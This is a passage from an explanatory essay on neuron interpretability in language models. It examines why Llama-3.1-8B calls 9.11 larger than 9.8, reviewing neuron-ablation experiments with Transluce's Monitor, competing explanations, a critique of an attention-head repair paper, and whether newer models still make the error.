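All of this work depends on neurons being reasonable units to study. But Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that SAE features were much more interpretable than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token. They had a language model write explanations of both kinds of unit, then tested whether another model could use the explanations to tell where each unit was active. A Monitor user does something similar when reading a description, so the result is direct evidence against Transluce's choice to use neurons.

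Arora and colleagues measured how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Neurons had done poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Circuits made of the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. SAE features still had a slight advantage over neurons with an older attribution method, but the two were about equal with RelP. A small circuit is easier to study, but it can still contain neurons that nobody can describe in a sentence.

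Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain neurons and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that look polysemantic have grown from one use into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A short description based on the phrase would miss its connection to the letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

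Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still fire on unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, fires on both password cracking and the Gospels, but contributes the same word in both cases. If many neurons are like this, describing their outputs as well as their inputs would make them look much less muddled than they did to Paulo and colleagues.

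Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. The researchers tested a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. They set all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks to zero, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

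That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed for the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if every neuron had a clear description, someone examining a larger model would have far more descriptions to read.

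## Why the model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Monitor's best-known demonstration is about a mistake that many chatbots made in 2024. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 9.11. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a similar question spread in China after one singer beat another in an online vote by 13.8% to 13.11%, and some viewers made the same mistake, insisting that 13.11% was more. Two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Baixiaoying, also gave the wrong answer at first, then corrected themselves when a user led them through the problem step by step.

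### The investigation

Meng and colleagues asked Llama whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, got the wrong answer and looked at which neurons were unusually active. The linter identified one group of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and another related to gravity. Both associations are understandable, since Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11 and falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared.

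A group of neurons about Bible verses appeared only when the researchers ranked the neurons by attribution instead. They then set the neurons matching "bible verses" and "terrorist attacks" to zero and asked again, and Llama correctly chose 9.8.

Transluce proposed that Llama partly treats the two numbers as Bible verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so the model would rank 9.11 as larger if it treats later as larger.

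The presence of a Bible group is weak evidence for this. About 0.4% of the descriptions in the database (roughly 3,700) concern the Bible, and they appear in unlikely places, including one of Dasdan and colleagues' trolley problems. The change in Llama's answer is better evidence, but it comes from only one answer to one question.

### The test on 1,280 questions

Meng and colleagues therefore tried the same intervention on a larger set of comparisons, all built like the original:

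20 whole-number parts × 4 one-digit decimals × 4 two-digit decimals × 2 orders × 2 versions of the question = 1,280

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 chosen at random | 54–57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% (77% in the write-up's text) |

Llama's initial error rate was 45%, barely better than guessing. Setting the Bible-verse neurons to zero cut it to 24%. With 1,280 questions, chance would typically change a score by only a percentage point or two, so the improvement is real. The further gain from the combined set is too small to mean much, whichever of the two figures is right.

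The researchers also tested neurons for other topics in which 11 follows 8 or 9. In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.8, and setting the software neurons to zero helped, but less than zeroing the Bible-verse neurons did. American rock climbers grade a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.9, but suppressing the climbing neurons did not help. Suppressing a topic's neurons therefore does not always help, even when the topic uses this kind of numbering.

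### Other explanations for the improvement

Meng and colleagues offered two alternatives to their own interpretation. First, irrelevant active neurons may interfere with the comparison whatever they represent, so removing them helps. Second, the neurons may have several roles. A neuron that activates most strongly on Bible verses may also help process numbers in general, which its description would not mention. They also warned that the result might be overfitted and not hold beyond the kind of example they had worked on.

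The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out distraction. Most neurons are barely active on any given question, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A stricter comparison would suppress neurons that are as active as the Bible-verse neurons and have equally large attributions, but concern an unrelated topic. If that also raised accuracy to about 76%, the Bible would have no special role in the explanation.

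Another possibility is that the intervention merely pushed Llama towards shorter numbers. In every test pair, the number with one decimal digit is larger, so a model that always picked the shorter number would score 100% without comparing anything. This possibility is inferred from the test's design, and there is no direct evidence that it happened. Testing pairs such as 9.2 and 9.85, in which the longer number is larger, would show whether it did. A bias towards shorter numbers would lower accuracy on these pairs. If the intervention instead stopped Llama from treating decimals as verses, accuracy should stay high, because 9.85 is larger as a decimal and also later as a verse.

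Models of this size sometimes answer by a crude rule. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several of them to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, and so scored about 50%. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the worked example that preceded each question, Llama-2 chose the first number every time. Meng and colleagues asked each pair in both orders, which protects against a preference for a position but not against a preference for short numbers.

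The same experiment gives some support to the idea that something interferes with a comparison Llama can otherwise make. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 55% of the mixed-notation questions correctly. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict which number was larger, and it was right 95% of the time. The activations therefore contained the information, though the model's answers often didn't reflect it. But the researchers did not test whether Llama uses this information, and their questions posed a different difficulty from comparing 9.8 with 9.11.

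### Do Bible verses need to come into it?

A simpler explanation is that the model compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes an answer in which another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, blames the way models split text into tokens. If 9.11 is split into "9", "." and "11", the model may compare the "11" with the "8" in 9.8.

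This account is compatible with the one about verses, since a model that reads the numbers as verses would also compare 11 with 8. The two accounts differ over whether the Bible-verse neurons help cause the error or merely accompany it. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Meng and colleagues raised accuracy without changing any tokens. Ni also recommends splitting numbers in a fixed way. Llama 3 does this, using blocks of up to three digits, but "11" and "8" are still single tokens.

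Other evidence also suggests that language models treat numbers partly as strings of characters. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It made errors on 8% of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit and 6% of those that differed in the units, although a model comparing values should rarely confuse numbers that are hundreds apart. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The judgments reflected both the distance between the values and the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. Telling the models whether to treat the numbers as values or as strings reduced this mixture but did not eliminate it.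 If a model holds two readings of "9.11" at once, the surrounding text or a set of active neurons could plausibly tip it towards either.

### A proposed repair in the attention heads

Sandoval (2025) studied the same error in the same model and found a way to fix it in the attention layers, as reported in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. Each attention layer in Llama has 32 *heads*, which work in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens.

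Sandoval first found that Llama's answer depended on the wording around the question. Llama was right in all 1,000 runs when "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" ended with "Answer:", but wrong in all 1,000 when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. It also failed every time in its official chat format, according to the introduction, though the results section gives a failure rate of 95%.

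Sandoval repaired the error by recording the output of the attention heads in layer 10 while Llama answered correctly, then inserting it while Llama processed the failing "Q:" format. Llama then answered correctly every time, and copying in the opposite direction produced the error every time. Copying from layer 9 or 11 did not work, and copying the output of whole layers, including the MLP, produced gibberish. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 was enough, while copying seven always failed and odd-numbered heads never helped.

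These results look extraordinarily clean, and there are good reasons to distrust them:

- Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt should then give the same answer, so 1,000 runs are one observation repeated, and the paper's confidence interval of 99.7 to 100% is meaningless. A 95% error rate is itself hard to explain under this setting.
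- The appendix gives the "Q:" format as the prompt that reliably produces the correct answer. The main text reports that this format always fails.
- Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each, would take more than 6.5 million runs. The paper reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing.
- A table comparing other models gives error rates such as 95% and 85% from ten runs each. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.
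- Sandoval dates the model's commitment to the right answer to layer 25, where "9" becomes its top prediction. But 9.11 starts with "9" too.

The repair also generalised poorly. Of five pairs of numbers, only two produced the error in the "Q:" format. The repair fixed 9.8 and 9.11, the pair on which Sandoval had developed it, but failed on 10.9 and 10.11. The paper nevertheless claims success on 80% of pairs. Heads in a transformer are numbered arbitrarily, and nothing in the design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so a perfect division between them would be a strange coincidence. The effect of the wording is much more believable, and anyone with a copy of Llama can check it in a few minutes.

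Sandoval also installed Monitor from its public code and used it to find neurons that fire on "9.11". Eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 seemed slightly more active in the failing format, with the most active of those listed going from 1.68 to 1.80. Steering them towards their values in the working format did not correct the answer. Sandoval concluded that the neurons that cause the error are the ones Llama needs to handle decimals, which would make the error impossible to fix by steering neurons.

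That conflicts with the 21-point gain that Meng and colleagues got from neurons alone. (Sandoval describes this gain as a 21% cut in the error rate, but the error rate fell by nearly half.) But the two interventions were very different. Sandoval nudged eight neurons chosen for small differences between formats, whereas Meng and colleagues zeroed a much larger group chosen by description. Sandoval never suppressed the Bible-verse neurons, so the paper neither replicates nor refutes the demonstration.

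If the repair in layer 10 is genuine, both accounts could still be true. Attention in layer 10 might carry information about the format to the tokens of "9.11", and MLP neurons in later layers might then respond to those tokens as a Bible verse. Changing either step could correct the answer. A test would be to apply the layer-10 repair and check whether the Bible-verse neurons become less active or lose their attribution. If they stayed just as active and influential while Llama answered correctly, the format probably doesn't cause the error through them.

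No one seems to have published a replication of the 1,280-question test. The reader who corrected Llama's count of the letter *r* in "berry" by suppressing neurons about rupees commented on Transluce's launch letter that the fix had "a similar shape" to the one for 9.8 and 9.11. The reader had tried for some time to debug such errors with SAEs before succeeding with Monitor. Success on a different error suggests that the procedure can be useful, but it does little to explain why Llama misjudges decimals.

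### Whether newer models make the error

By July 2025, leading models had stopped making this mistake when simply asked which number is bigger. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, asked a range of models to compare those two numbers, and all answered correctly.

Related errors lasted longer in models that answer without reasoning first. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported giving several versions of GPT-5 the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The chat version, which does not reason before answering, was right 4 times out of 50, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 47 times. Layout again affected accuracy, with the chat version right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% when the same text was spread over three. Another user found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The added zero doesn't change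 the value, but the digits after the decimal points become 90 and 11 instead of 9 and 11.

United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5, in one mode of Microsoft 365, answered x = −0.21 for the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11. The correct answer is 0.79, exactly one more, so the model may have got the decimal digits right while treating 10.11 as the larger number.

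These models are now more than a year old. Ni's August 2026 survey still lists 9.11 > 9.9 among the errors of state-of-the-art models, but its tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 include no separate result for that pair.

Some models had also overcorrected. When Liang asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the version numbers as decimals.
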